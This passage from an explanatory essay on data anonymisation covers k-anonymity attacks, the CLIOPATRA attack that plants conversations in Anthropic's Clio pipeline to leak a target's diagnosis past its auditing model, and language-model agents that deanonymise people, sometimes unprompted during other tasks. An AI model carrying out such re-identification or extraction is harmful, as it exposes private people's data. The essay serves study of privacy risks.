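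This fits quite well with the EDPB's distinction between learning about a population and learning about a person, since t-closeness allows anyone to know the overall distribution. But the protection again makes the data less useful. At $t = 0$, every group has the same mix of illnesses as the whole table, so nobody could learn from the published data that an illness is more common in one postcode than another.

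All of these methods need a correct list of quasi-identifiers. Sweeney's paper explicitly assumes that the data holder can identify the attributes that also appear in outside sources, and acknowledges that people may be easier to identify if the holder gets this wrong. After the Netflix case, critics argued that nobody could identify those attributes reliably, while defenders of the methods replied that experts were good at it.

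### Learning from what the publisher hid

In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) challenged an assumption both sides had left unexamined, that k-anonymity would protect people if the publisher treated every attribute as a quasi-identifier. In Owen's table, this would mean generalising the diagnosis as well. Under this rule, l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity because no separate sensitive attribute is left.

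Cohen's attack, called downcoding, recovers some of the detail that the publisher removed from the published table. The attacker needs no outside information about any individual. The attack exploits two properties that publishers usually want. A hierarchical method generalises through fixed levels, for example from city to state to country. A minimal method doesn't generalise any record further than k-anonymity requires. Both properties make the published data more useful, but a reader can use them together to work out why each value is missing.

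Cohen's smallest example has four people and two yes-or-no attributes, with $k = 2$:

| Old (original) | Rich (original) | Old (published) | Rich (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | hidden |
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | hidden |
| No | No | No | No |

In the published version, the two old people look the same and so do the two young ones. But a reader who knows that the method is minimal can work out that exactly one of the old people is rich. If both were rich, or neither was, their records would have matched already and the publisher would have had no reason to hide their wealth. The reader can now write down a table with exactly one old, rich person in it, which 2-anonymity was supposed to prevent.

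The same reasoning works on larger tables, and Cohen's theorems quantify how well. For example, ten patients might have similar results on 40 blood tests, except that one of them has unusual results on about half the tests. To make the ten records identical, a minimal method widens the published range for those tests and leaves the others narrow. A reader who sees which ranges are wide can infer that one of the ten had unusual results on those tests and normal results on the rest. There are about a trillion possible patterns of normal and unusual results, so if each test was equally likely to come out either way, this one probably fits nobody else in the country.

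For data of roughly this shape, Cohen proved that every minimal hierarchical method is vulnerable, whatever the value of $k$. The attacker refines at least three-eighths of each record's attributes in a fixed fraction of the records, with a probability that approaches 1 as the table grows. A second theorem covers every attribute of every record, but for a more contrived dataset and ladder. In both cases the attacker knows $k$, the ladder and the general distribution of the data. Both $k$ and the ladder are normally public, since users can't interpret the table without the ladder.

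Cohen argues that such precise descriptions show that k-anonymity fails to anonymise data under the GDPR. This goes somewhat further than the EDPB's draft, which doesn't treat uniqueness as decisive. A description that fits a single patient's blood tests helps identify that patient only if someone can get the test results elsewhere.

### Three students on LinkedIn

Cohen's practical attack, which did not use downcoding, targeted records that Harvard and MIT had published on 476,532 students who took their online courses on the edX platform. The records included each student's demographic details, courses, grades and number of forum posts. To comply with FERPA, the US law on the privacy of student records, the universities made the data k-anonymous with $k = 5$, but separately for each of 17 overlapping sets of attributes, such as the set of courses a student took, or a student's sex, birth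 year, country and forum posts in one particular course. When Cohen combined the sets, 33,925 students (7.1%) had unique records.

Many of those records were unique only because other students had left their sex, birth year or education blank. When Cohen let each blank stand for any value, 9,125 students were still unique. The data also didn't satisfy all 17 of its own conditions. 245 students were unique by their list of courses alone, probably because the universities removed more records after checking that condition.

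The universities also hadn't counted course certificates as quasi-identifiers, although edX was working with LinkedIn at the time to let people display them on their profiles. A future employer could look up an applicant's certificates, find the matching record and see which other courses the applicant had started and failed. Cohen tried this with a one-month LinkedIn subscription, which cost $119.95. He searched by hand for 135 students who had unusual sets of certificates and had failed to complete a course. He matched three and estimated his confidence in the matches at 90 to 95%. He couldn't confirm them because his ethics board had told him not to contact the students. After he reported the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

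Twenty students had enrolled in all 16 courses in the data, so they could have counted everyone's forum posts in each course. Those counts alone would have let any of the twenty identify 120 people and read their grades.

### What the defenders say

Defenders of these methods have two main replies. The first is that the famous attacks succeeded against carelessly prepared data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* made this argument about a later study by Sweeney, which again used birth date, ZIP code and sex to identify people, this time in a public genome project. The Forum called the work important but not an indictment of de-identification. On this view, a competent publisher wouldn't release full birth dates alongside full ZIP codes. Cohen cites a review by El Emam and colleagues that dismissed attacks on health data on similar grounds.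 The second reply, which Cohen takes from a 2014 paper by Cavoukian and Castro, is that re-identification requires a highly skilled expert and is therefore of little practical concern.

The edX case is a good answer to both. Harvard professors with expertise in privacy oversaw the release, the universities' lawyers advised on it, and the attack required only a subscription and some patience. Even if any expert should have thought of the certificates, this team missed them, and other publishers will miss things too. The case isn't evidence that re-identification is common, though. Cohen chose the 135 students because they were easy to match, and he still found only three.

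The defenders have a better case against downcoding. Cohen built the data and the ladders for his theorems, and he didn't test the attack on any real dataset or on the software that publishers use. As far as he knows, none of that software guarantees a minimal result. He replies that even a contrived counterexample shows that the protection depends on an assumption nobody had stated. That seems right about guarantees, but a hospital can't use it to work out how much risk its own table carries. In UChicago News' *Common deidentification methods don't fully protect data privacy, study finds*, Cohen says that publishers can use these methods as one layer of protection but shouldn't sanitise a dataset, publish it and consider their privacy obligations finished.

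### Groups of conversations

AI companies now apply the same idea to what people tell chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, wants to know what people use it for without having its staff read their conversations. It built a system for this, described in *Clio* (2024) and since renamed Anthropic Insights. Clio works in four main steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
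2. The system turns the descriptions into embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and discards any cluster with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system discards those graded 1 or 2.

The minimum cluster size corresponds to $k$. But k-anonymity requires identical quasi-identifiers within a group, while the conversations in a cluster are only similar, and a model selects the details that go into the summary. In Anthropic's own tests, Clio recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and an audit covering 5,000 conversations found no clusters with private data.

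*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds their own conversations. A minimum of 50 is supposed to mean that a summary describes 50 people's conversations. But if the attacker wrote 49 of them, anything in the summary that isn't in those 49 must come from the remaining person. The group is large enough to satisfy k-anonymity, but it contains only one person whose information the attacker doesn't already know. The attack adds conversations that resemble the target's and manipulates the models so that the private detail reaches the summary.

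The attack never touched Anthropic's live system or real patients. Annamalai and colleagues ran a local copy of Clio on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added 100 artificial medical chats as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one or more symptoms, and wanted to learn the target's disease from a list of 47. In the strictest version the attacker gave an answer only when a summary contained one, and otherwise abstained:

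| Models running the copy | WildChat conversations | Symptoms known | Targets with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

The Claude answers were all correct, and only one of the Qwen answers was wrong. A language model that guessed the disease from the age, sex and one symptom, without seeing any summaries, was right 22% of the time. The study's headline figure of 65% comes from running Clio's instructions on models that Anthropic hadn't designed them for. The Claude rows are more relevant to Anthropic's system, and they show the attack getting much weaker as the collection grows, because the inserted conversations less often end up in the same cluster as the target's. At 100,000 conversations, 2% means two of the 100 targets. Annamalai and colleagues still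 count this as a serious failure, since the attacker knows those two answers are right, and the attack's failure on the other 98 targets doesn't protect these two people.

The final audit step did not help. Across all the models tested, the attacker had read the disease from 163 summaries. The auditing model flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible grade. Its stated reasons were that the summaries had no names or places and that age and sex are common demographic details. Publishers made the same mistake with Weld's records, missing the risk of combining attributes that each looked harmless.

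Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, wrote in *Research highlight* that researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity fails against people who can add records. He also wrote that Anthropic may not need stronger protection in practice, because it probably restricts access to the system and analyses only a sample of conversations. But he objected that Anthropic presented the design as safe in itself, without relying on either of these limits in its privacy analysis.

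### Anthropic's reply and the 2026 audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring defences such as better filtering and restricted access. In August 2026, however, it widened access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each used the system to study roughly 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers saw only summaries and counts, which Anthropic then published.

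Anthropic hired a privacy lab at Imperial College London to attack the results before publication. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more, and didn't re-identify anyone. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's summary repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since the project has many unrelated users, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. Anthropic judges its releases by the EDPB's three draft criteria for anonymous data, and assumes an attacker has the best AI models and any information the public could find.

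The appendix also discusses attacks that use planted conversations, which Anthropic considers possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, land in the same cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

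Annamalai and colleagues don't think this rules out their attack, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and attackers can read the public summaries. They say the system's privacy now depends mainly on how impractical it is to insert a great many conversations, perhaps millions, and they cite reports that malicious actors already do this routinely. They would prefer a system built on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one conversation can change the output. One such system leaked much less in their tests, but its summaries were less useful.

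The audit does not settle this disagreement, because it didn't test what a determined attacker could make the system reveal. Imperial's team worked from finished summaries, and its results are decent evidence that ordinary output rarely exposes people. Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence against an attacker. If Anthropic analyses one conversation in a thousand, an attacker must plant about 49,000 conversations for 49 to be sampled, and the target's conversation has only a one in a thousand chance of being included. The attack is therefore a poor way to spy on a particular person, but sampling offers less protection against someone who targets thousands of people and is content to learn about any of them.

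### When identifying people gets cheaper

It is much harder to argue that re-identification takes rare skill now that language models can search the web and act as agents. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had agents match people in the Netflix data. With the sparsest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of them, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In a separate benchmark, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked, while doing another task, so the EDPB's warning that people can identify others by accident evidently applies to software too.

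Agents can also identify people from ordinary writing, without a table of records. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues describe a system that extracts clues about identity from a person's posts, uses embeddings to find similar profiles elsewhere, and then uses a model to reason about the best candidates and weed out false matches. With full internet access, their agent re-identified users of the forum Hacker News at high precision, doing work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. It also identified people who took part in Anthropic's interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which the company had published as a dataset in December 2025. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), published a month before the Lermen and Swanson paper, examined the same dataset.

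None of these studies attacked a k-anonymous table, so they don't show that agents can break one. But they do affect the list of quasi-identifiers. Suppose a record shares its listed quasi-identifiers with $k - 1$ others, and an agent finds out $m$ more facts about the person that also appear in the published data, in columns the publisher thought nobody could look up. If one person in ten shares each fact, and the facts are independent, the expected number of other records that still fit is

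$$\frac{k - 1}{10^m}$$

With $k = 5$, one extra fact leaves 0.4 other records on average, so the person is more likely than not to be the only one left. With $k = 100$, two extra facts leave about one other record on average, and three leave 0.1. Making the groups twenty times larger therefore protects against only one or two more facts, and it loses a lot of detail.

A publisher can avoid this by treating every column as a quasi-identifier, because outside facts can't distinguish records that are identical in every column. But it then has to generalise every column, and if it generalises them as little as possible, the data may be vulnerable to downcoding. This approach doesn't work for interviews and forum posts, because making five transcripts identical would remove what makes each one worth reading. Once copies of the data are circulating, the publisher also can't raise $k$ or add quasi-identifiers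 in those copies, even if outside information becomes easier to find.

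## Detecting one person's data in totals, averages and synthetic data

A publisher can also keep the records to itself and release only totals, averages or artificial data made from them. Outsiders can still sometimes work backwards from a total to one person's figure, or to the fact that the person's data went into it. Premise 2 of the blending argument is therefore open to doubt even here, where it looks safest because there is no row to link to a name.

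### Subtraction

The EDPB's draft guidelines give a simple example. A company announces that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, five of whom form a team that earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. A rule against publishing totals for fewer than five people, which is roughly k-anonymity applied to totals, would have allowed both figures.

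Under the relative test, the announcement reveals the salary only to people who can get the internal report. But the company has to consider each total together with every other total that overlaps with it. A statistics office that publishes tables by age, sex and neighbourhood has too many overlaps to check by hand.

### Rebuilding a whole database

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who has accurate enough totals for enough different groups can rebuild most of the data behind them. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) gives a short version of the proof.

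Suppose a hospital has $n$ patients, and an attacker knows who they are but not which of them have diabetes. For every possible group of patients, the hospital publishes the number of diabetics in the group as a share of all $n$ patients, with an error of at most $\alpha$. The attacker goes through every possible list of diabetics and picks one that agrees with each published figure to within $\alpha$. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies.

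Whichever list the attacker picks will be mostly right. One of the groups is exactly the patients without diabetes. The true figure for that group is zero, so the hospital published at most $\alpha$, and the attacker's list wrongly includes at most $2\alpha n$ of those patients. By the same reasoning, the list misses at most $2\alpha n$ of the actual diabetics, so it is wrong about at most $4\alpha n$ patients in total. If the hospital's figures are accurate to within one percentage point, the attacker gets at least 96% of the patients right.

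Nobody could carry out this version, since even 100 patients form more than $10^{30}$ groups. But a later method by Dwork and Yekhanin needs only $2n$ well-chosen totals for $n$ patients, and gets at most a fraction $16\alpha^2 n$ of the patients wrong, where $\alpha$ is the largest error in any total divided by $n$. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and rounds each of the 20,000 totals to the nearest ten, an error of at most five patients. The attacker again gets at least 96% right, and the computation is quick. If the errors can reach 25 patients, the formula no longer guarantees that the attacker gets any patients right. A textbook quoted in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* states the general rule: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

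The US Census Bureau investigated whether somebody could rebuild individual records from its published tables. According to eCampusOntario's *Types of Privacy Attacks*, that investigation led the Bureau to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Demographers who work with census data objected that the Bureau had not compared its rebuilt records with guesses. This is a fair objection, because guesses often succeed. If a block has 100 residents with ages spread evenly over 80 years, a made-up resident, such as a woman of 34, will match somebody there about 47% of the time. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence that the rebuilding worked until one subtracts the matches that guessing would produce.

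The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which holds for any data and so can't depend on lucky guesses about typical people. The objection also matters less for some records than for others. Desfontaines describes an attacker who repeats the reconstruction many times and counts how often each record appears. Records that appear in every version are much more likely to be right than those that appear in a tenth of them. An attacker can act on the most consistent records and ignore the rest, even if the overall match rate is poor.

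### One person's DNA in a pool

An attacker who only wants to know whether a given person's data went into an output or a model can succeed with fewer or rougher figures. Working this out from the output or model is called membership inference. The attacker usually has the person's data already.

The best-known early case comes from genetics. To find inherited causes of a disease, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter (SNPs). Many studies published only how common each variant was in the whole group, partly to protect the participants. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who has a participant's DNA profile can use these figures to detect that the person took part.

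Their method uses three numbers for each SNP $j$. The first is the frequency of one variant in the person's own DNA, $Y_j$, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because everyone has two copies. The others are its frequency in the mixture, $M_j$, and in a reference population of similar ancestry, $Pop_j$. The method then computes

$$D_j = |Y_j - Pop_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

which is positive when the person's DNA is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. One SNP is almost worthless as evidence, so Homer and colleagues averaged $D_j$ over all $s$ SNPs and compared the average with its expected random variation:

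$$T = \frac{\bar{D}}{SD(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

For an outsider, $T$ should be close to zero. For somebody in the mixture, many tiny shifts in the same direction add up.

Homer and colleagues tested their method on real mixtures of DNA. In the two hardest, 184 people supplied 95% of the DNA and another 41 or 47 people supplied the remaining 5%, an average of about 0.1% each. The method detected every one of these smaller contributors and did not flag anyone whose DNA was absent. The results were about as clear with 50,000 SNPs as with the full 504,605, and in simulations the method also worked on mixtures of 1,000 people. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, which fund much of this research, restricted access to aggregate genetic statistics.

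The method's mistakes were all in mixtures of only two people, where it also flagged their parents and children, who share half their DNA. Its results depend on the reference population too. If the mixture comes mostly from Finns and the reference population doesn't, a Finn who never took part may look like a participant.

### People and attributes

One person's data can't be detected in a single average of a thousand people, but this method works because studies publish many averages about the same people.

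Suppose a publisher releases the averages of $m$ independent attributes for $n$ people, and an attacker knows how common each attribute is in the population. Let $y_j$ be the target's value for attribute $j$, $q_j$ the published average, $p_j$ the population average and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation. The attacker adds up

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{(y_j - p_j)(q_j - p_j)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

If the target isn't in the data, the terms are positive as often as they are negative in effect, so $S$ averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the target is in the data, they have moved each published average slightly towards their own value, by $1/n$ of the difference. This raises the average of $S$ to about $m/n$. The signal, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

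$$\frac{m/n}{\sqrt{m/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

Adding people weakens the signal and adding attributes strengthens it. The last column below gives the share of members an attacker would detect while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders:

| People ($n$) | Attributes ($m$) | Signal | Members detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 6% |
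| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 3.2 | 94% |

Whether an average of a thousand people is safe also depends on how many attributes it covers. With 100 attributes, an attacker finds barely more than the 5% of people that random flagging would find, but with 10,000, the attacker finds nearly everyone. In *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues used a more careful analysis of this kind to advise geneticists on how many SNPs they could publish.

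Real attributes aren't independent. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so 500,000 of them carry less information than 500,000 separate coin tosses. The same is true of the pixels in Mira's face if the company makes it by averaging 4,000 photographs. The picture has perhaps a million pixels, but each is nearly the same as the ones beside it. An attacker would also need the exact photograph the company used and would have to align it in the same way. The formula needs an estimate of how many pixels are effectively independent before it can be applied to Mira, but it does show that a photograph's 1/4,000 share of the average isn't enough to determine whether it can be detected.

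Unusual people are also easier to detect. For a particular person, $m$ in the formula should be replaced by the sum of $(y_j - p_j)^2/\sigma_j^2$, which averages $m$ over the population but is larger for people with rare traits. Suppose a publisher releases averages over a group of 1,000 people for 100 traits, each found in 1% of the population. Someone with one of these traits, the average number, gives a signal of 0.3, while someone with ten gives a signal of about 1. Similarly, Dana was detectable in the pitch example because her voice, at 240 hertz, was far from everyone else's.

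### When the averages are inaccurate

A publisher might hope to defeat this attack by making the averages less accurate. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, showed that moderate inaccuracy isn't enough if there are many attributes. Their attacker doesn't know the population averages and has data on just one other person, $z$, chosen at random from the population. With each attribute coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the attacker computes how strongly the target $y$ agrees with the published figures $q$, and how strongly the stranger does:

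$$\sum_j y_j q_j - \sum_j z_j q_j$$

If the target isn't in the data, neither person is, and the difference should be close to zero. A large difference is evidence that the target is in the data. The attacker doesn't need to know how the publisher distorted the figures, because any figures that are still informative must reflect the data to some extent, and so must match the people in it slightly more closely than people outside it.

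Under these weak assumptions, the attacker needs many more attributes. With exact averages and a large reference group, the number needed grows in proportion to $n$. With rough averages and one stranger, it grows in proportion to $n^2$, or roughly a million attributes for 1,000 people. The guarantee is also weaker, since it covers only one person in the data. More accurate figures expose more people. If the error is about $\alpha$ and the attacker has a large enough reference group, the attack finds roughly $1/\alpha^2$ people.

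A publisher could get averages of similar accuracy by picking about $1/\alpha^2$ people at random and averaging only their data. The people picked would lose their protection and everyone else would be completely safe. Dwork and colleagues prove that no other method of comparable accuracy lets an attacker find far fewer people. They say they often hear weak protections defended on the ground that only a few people will be hurt. Someone who accepts that defence could simply publish averages from a small sample. Doing so would not satisfy the EDPB, which counts an attack as successful even if it works against only one person.

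### How companies test synthetic data

Some synthetic data generators blend very few people at a time. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SMOTE, which takes a real record $p$, picks one of its nearest neighbours $q$, and creates the record $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q$ for a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the two people are similar, the new record is nearly a copy of both. Other generators estimate how often combinations of attributes occur in the real data, then draw new records with the same frequencies.

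Companies usually check the result by looking for copies. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, half of the leading vendors rely only on tests of similarity. The company sets aside some real records that the generator never sees, then runs three checks:

- The synthetic data shouldn't contain more exact copies of training records than the set-aside data does.
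- Synthetic records shouldn't be closer to their nearest training records than the set-aside records are. Companies usually compare the closest 5% of each.
- The same must hold after dividing each distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record, which is meant to protect outliers.

Measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record catches a generator that outputs slightly altered training data. But the company compares only one summary figure for the whole dataset. A few near-copies can go unnoticed if most of the synthetic records are a little further from the training data than real records not used in training would be.

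More seriously, synthetic data can reveal that someone was in the original data without containing anything close to a copy of their record. Synthetic data is useful because it preserves the averages and correlations of the original. If it preserves 10,000 averages for 1,000 people, an attacker can calculate those averages from the synthetic records and apply the formula above. The theorem about rebuilding a database also implies that an attacker could reconstruct the original from synthetic data that gave accurate answers to every question about it. A company therefore has to choose some questions for which its synthetic data will give inaccurate answers.

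Ganev and De Cristofaro also object to testing one dataset at a time, since many companies now let customers generate as much data as they like. Random variation in a single synthetic dataset partly hides what the generator learned, but a customer who produces a thousand datasets can average most of that variation away. The test scores can also leak information. Vendors compute them from the real records and show them to clients without adding noise, so each score is an exact statistic about the people in the data.

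### What stronger tests found

A more demanding test measures what an attacker could work out about one person. The strongest attacks use shadow models, which are practice copies of the generator. To find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, the attacker collects similar records from elsewhere and assembles many practice datasets, half of which include that person's record. The attacker trains a copy of the generator on each dataset, then trains a classifier to tell from the synthetic output whether the record was in the input. The attacker then applies the classifier to the company's published data.

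In Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, this took 1,200 training runs for every attack. They work for Aindo, a company that sells a synthetic data generator, and they included Aindo's own product among the 11 they tested. The training sets contained 1,000 records each. These are some of their results for Adult, a standard collection of census records. A score of 50% means the attack did no better than guessing, and a distance score at or below 50% raises no alarm:

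| Generator | Distance test | Attack on the most unusual person | Attack on a typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 13% | 59% | 54% |
| ARF | 20% | 63% | 51% |
| Aindo | 48% | 63% | 54% |
| SynthPop | 57% | 79% | 67% |
| BayNet | 76% | 83% | 82% |
| PrivBayes, more noise | 1% | 51% | 50% |
| PrivBayes, less noise | 34% | 80% | 66% |

ARF comfortably passes the distance test, and the attack reveals little about a typical person, but the most unusual person is at some risk. PrivBayes uses differential privacy, and its two rows show how much its protection depends on the amount of noise added. With little noise, it passes the distance test but still leaks about as much as SynthPop, which doesn't use differential privacy.

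Across three data collections, the distance test detected a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of generator and data. The shadow-model attack required too much computation to run on all 33. In the 21 combinations where it was run, it detected a risk in 19 when it targeted the most unusual record and in 9 when it targeted a median one. Scassola and colleagues counted a risk as detected if every repetition scored above 50%. They usually ran four repetitions, so an attack that guessed at random would pass about one time in 16, and luck could account for only one or two detections in each set of 21.

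These attacks assume a well-equipped attacker who has the target's complete record, can train the same generator, and has 10 to 50 times as much similar data as the company used. A score of 63% is also far from proof that a particular person's data was used. And because the training sets had only 1,000 people, the results may overstate the risk from a release based on a million. But the comparison with the distance test doesn't depend on how realistic the attacker is. Both methods were tried on the same generators, and the distance test, which many companies rely on, missed most of what the attacks found.

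Scassola and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation because it trains the generator only twice, on two different sets of people. A classifier learns to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, and the tester then checks whether it can also tell which set each real person belonged to. This test detected a risk in 24 of the 33 combinations. Its scores tracked those of the attack fairly well for a median person, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.17 for the most unusual person. A good score is therefore weak reassurance for the most unusual people, who need it most.

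In *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) explain why these people fare worse. A generator scores best on its training measure when it models common patterns accurately. Common records are hard to tell apart, but rare ones leave traces that little else in the data could have produced. Patients with rare diseases or members of small minorities may therefore be the most likely to stand out, and a test that averages over everyone will tend to overlook them.

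Distance tests have some defenders. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2026), whose lead researchers also work at Aindo, added risk to synthetic datasets and tested whether the usual measures detected it. Most did, and in the simplest experiments the measured risk was typically proportional to the added risk. But those experiments added risk by copying real records into the synthetic data, which is what distance tests are designed to detect. The two studies are compatible if distance tests detect copies well but subtler traces poorly.

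Many researchers do not test whether their synthetic data protects privacy. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite a review of 92 papers on synthetic data, of which 78 presented it as a way to protect privacy and only 39 measured privacy. Zhao and colleagues audited papers at major machine learning conferences and found that, at one 2025 conference, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or a test attack.

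Studies of these attacks can also overstate what leaks. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) generated many artificial records, grouped them into clusters, and took the most central record of each cluster. They counted each central record that lay close enough to a real record as a successful attack, and concluded that synthetic data leaks membership even when the generator uses differential privacy. But a central record should lie close to the records of many real people, including people whose data the generator never saw. To demonstrate a membership leak, they would have to show that the central records are closer to the training data than to a fresh sample of similar people.

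### Models trained on pictures and text

OpenDP's *how to use the repository*, a guide to a collection of privacy attacks, describes membership inference as the standard method for studying what large neural networks reveal about their training data. The attacker gives the model an item, such as a paragraph, and measures how well the model predicts it. A good prediction alone is weak evidence that the item was in the training data, because some items are easy for any model to predict, such as the next line of a famous song or an image of a plain blue sky. The attacker therefore also needs to know how well a model would have predicted the item without training on it.

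As with synthetic data, the most direct way to find out is to train comparison models, some with the item and some without. If $\ell$ is the target model's error on item $x$, the attacker computes

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(\ell \mid \text{trained with } x)}{P(\ell \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

A ratio well above 1 is evidence that $x$ was in the training data. The ratio accounts for the item's difficulty, because an easy paragraph produces a small error in both groups of models.

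Early attacks that tried to detect whether a text was in a large language model's training data mostly did little better than chance. A developer may train the model on most passages only once or a few times among trillions of words, so a single passage changes the model's settings very little. Outsiders also couldn't afford to train comparison models of that size, so they used cheaper substitutes. Training text can also be hard to distinguish from other text, because an article the developer never collected may share many phrases with one it did. Some attacks appeared to work, but they had compared old training text with newer text from outside and mostly detected the difference in age.

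Researchers found clearer traces in later attacks. Zhao and colleagues summarise work from 2025 in which researchers planted marker passages in training data. Passages that resembled the rest of the data leaked at far higher rates than random strings, so a developer who tests a model only with random strings may underestimate the risk. In other experiments, training a language model further on synthetic text made membership inference and the extraction of personal information more successful. A company therefore can't assume that replacing real conversations with artificial ones removes the traces of the original writers.

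Researchers can test an image generator by adding noise to a picture and measuring how accurately the model restores it. Zhao and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which diffusion models restored their training pictures more accurately than new ones, even when they produced no copies. So an attacker with access to the model may detect an artist's work in the training data even where, as Dai and Gifford found, removing that work would barely change a given output.

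A person who supplied many items is also easier to detect than any one of the items. If each passage by a scriptwriter gives a signal of 0.1 standard deviations, too weak to use alone, and the signals are independent, then 400 passages together give a signal of $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$ standard deviations. Some of the thousands of writers behind Mira's way of speaking may therefore be much easier to detect than others, depending mainly on how much of their work the company collected and how unusual it is.

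### Extracting the data itself

In an extraction attack, somebody gets a model to output part of its training data. Mustaquim and colleagues note that large models sometimes repeat rare training passages word for word. Someone who asks a language model for an address and gets a stranger's real one has learned something new, whereas a membership attacker already had the record.

Extraction is usually stronger evidence about the training data, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long and distinctive passage by chance. But it doesn't show where the developer found the passage. If a thousand websites quote a poem, a model may reproduce it even if the developer never collected the poet's own page.

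A filter that stops a model from printing long passages from its training data can block extraction without preventing membership inference, because the model itself is unchanged and its predictions may still be unusually accurate for text it has seen. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a filter may be why an audit finds no leaked secrets. Looking only at outputs is therefore not enough to test premise 2. Even if a search for copies shows that a blend repeats nobody's data, a different test of the same model may reveal whose data went into it.

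### What a detected membership proves

A positive result is more likely to be right if the attacker already had good reason to think the person took part. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with 10,000 published attributes, the attack detects 94% of members and wrongly flags 5% of outsiders. If an insurer has good reason to put the chance that a customer took part at 50%, a positive result raises it to about 95%. But if the insurer tests everyone in a city of a million that includes all 1,000 participants, it will flag about 940 of them along with some 50,000 other people, and less than 2% of its positive results will be right. With 100,000 attributes, the signal would be 10 standard deviations, and a strict threshold would find practically every participant with less than one false alarm expected in the whole city.

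Even a correct result may show only that the data contains something very like the target's record, not that it came from the target. Homer and colleagues' method flagged parents whose children were in the mixture, and an attack on a language model may flag the target's essay because the developer collected somebody else's copy of it.

What the attacker learns about the person depends on what the people in the data have in common, as with the EDPB's rowing club. If the data covers every resident of a country, membership reveals only what the attacker could have assumed. The phone company's collection of photographs is probably close to that case, since being one of several thousand faces from the internet reveals little about a person.

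For Mira's sources, membership inference may be more useful as evidence than dangerous as an attack. A voice actor who suspects that the company used her recordings could test whether its voice model responds differently to them than to recordings it wasn't trained on. She would need access to the model and a good set of comparison recordings, and the company could answer that the result was a false positive or came from somebody else's copy of her recordings. Even a convincing result would show only that her recordings were in the training data, not that Mira sounds like her or would sound any different without her.

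## Whether mixed faces and voices can still be recognised

Premise 2 of the blending argument also implies that nobody can recognise a source's face or voice in a blend. Researchers have tested this with averaged faces, portraits that combine two people, computer-generated faces and disguised voices. Recognition depends mostly on how many people are in the blend and how alike they are.

### How software compares two faces

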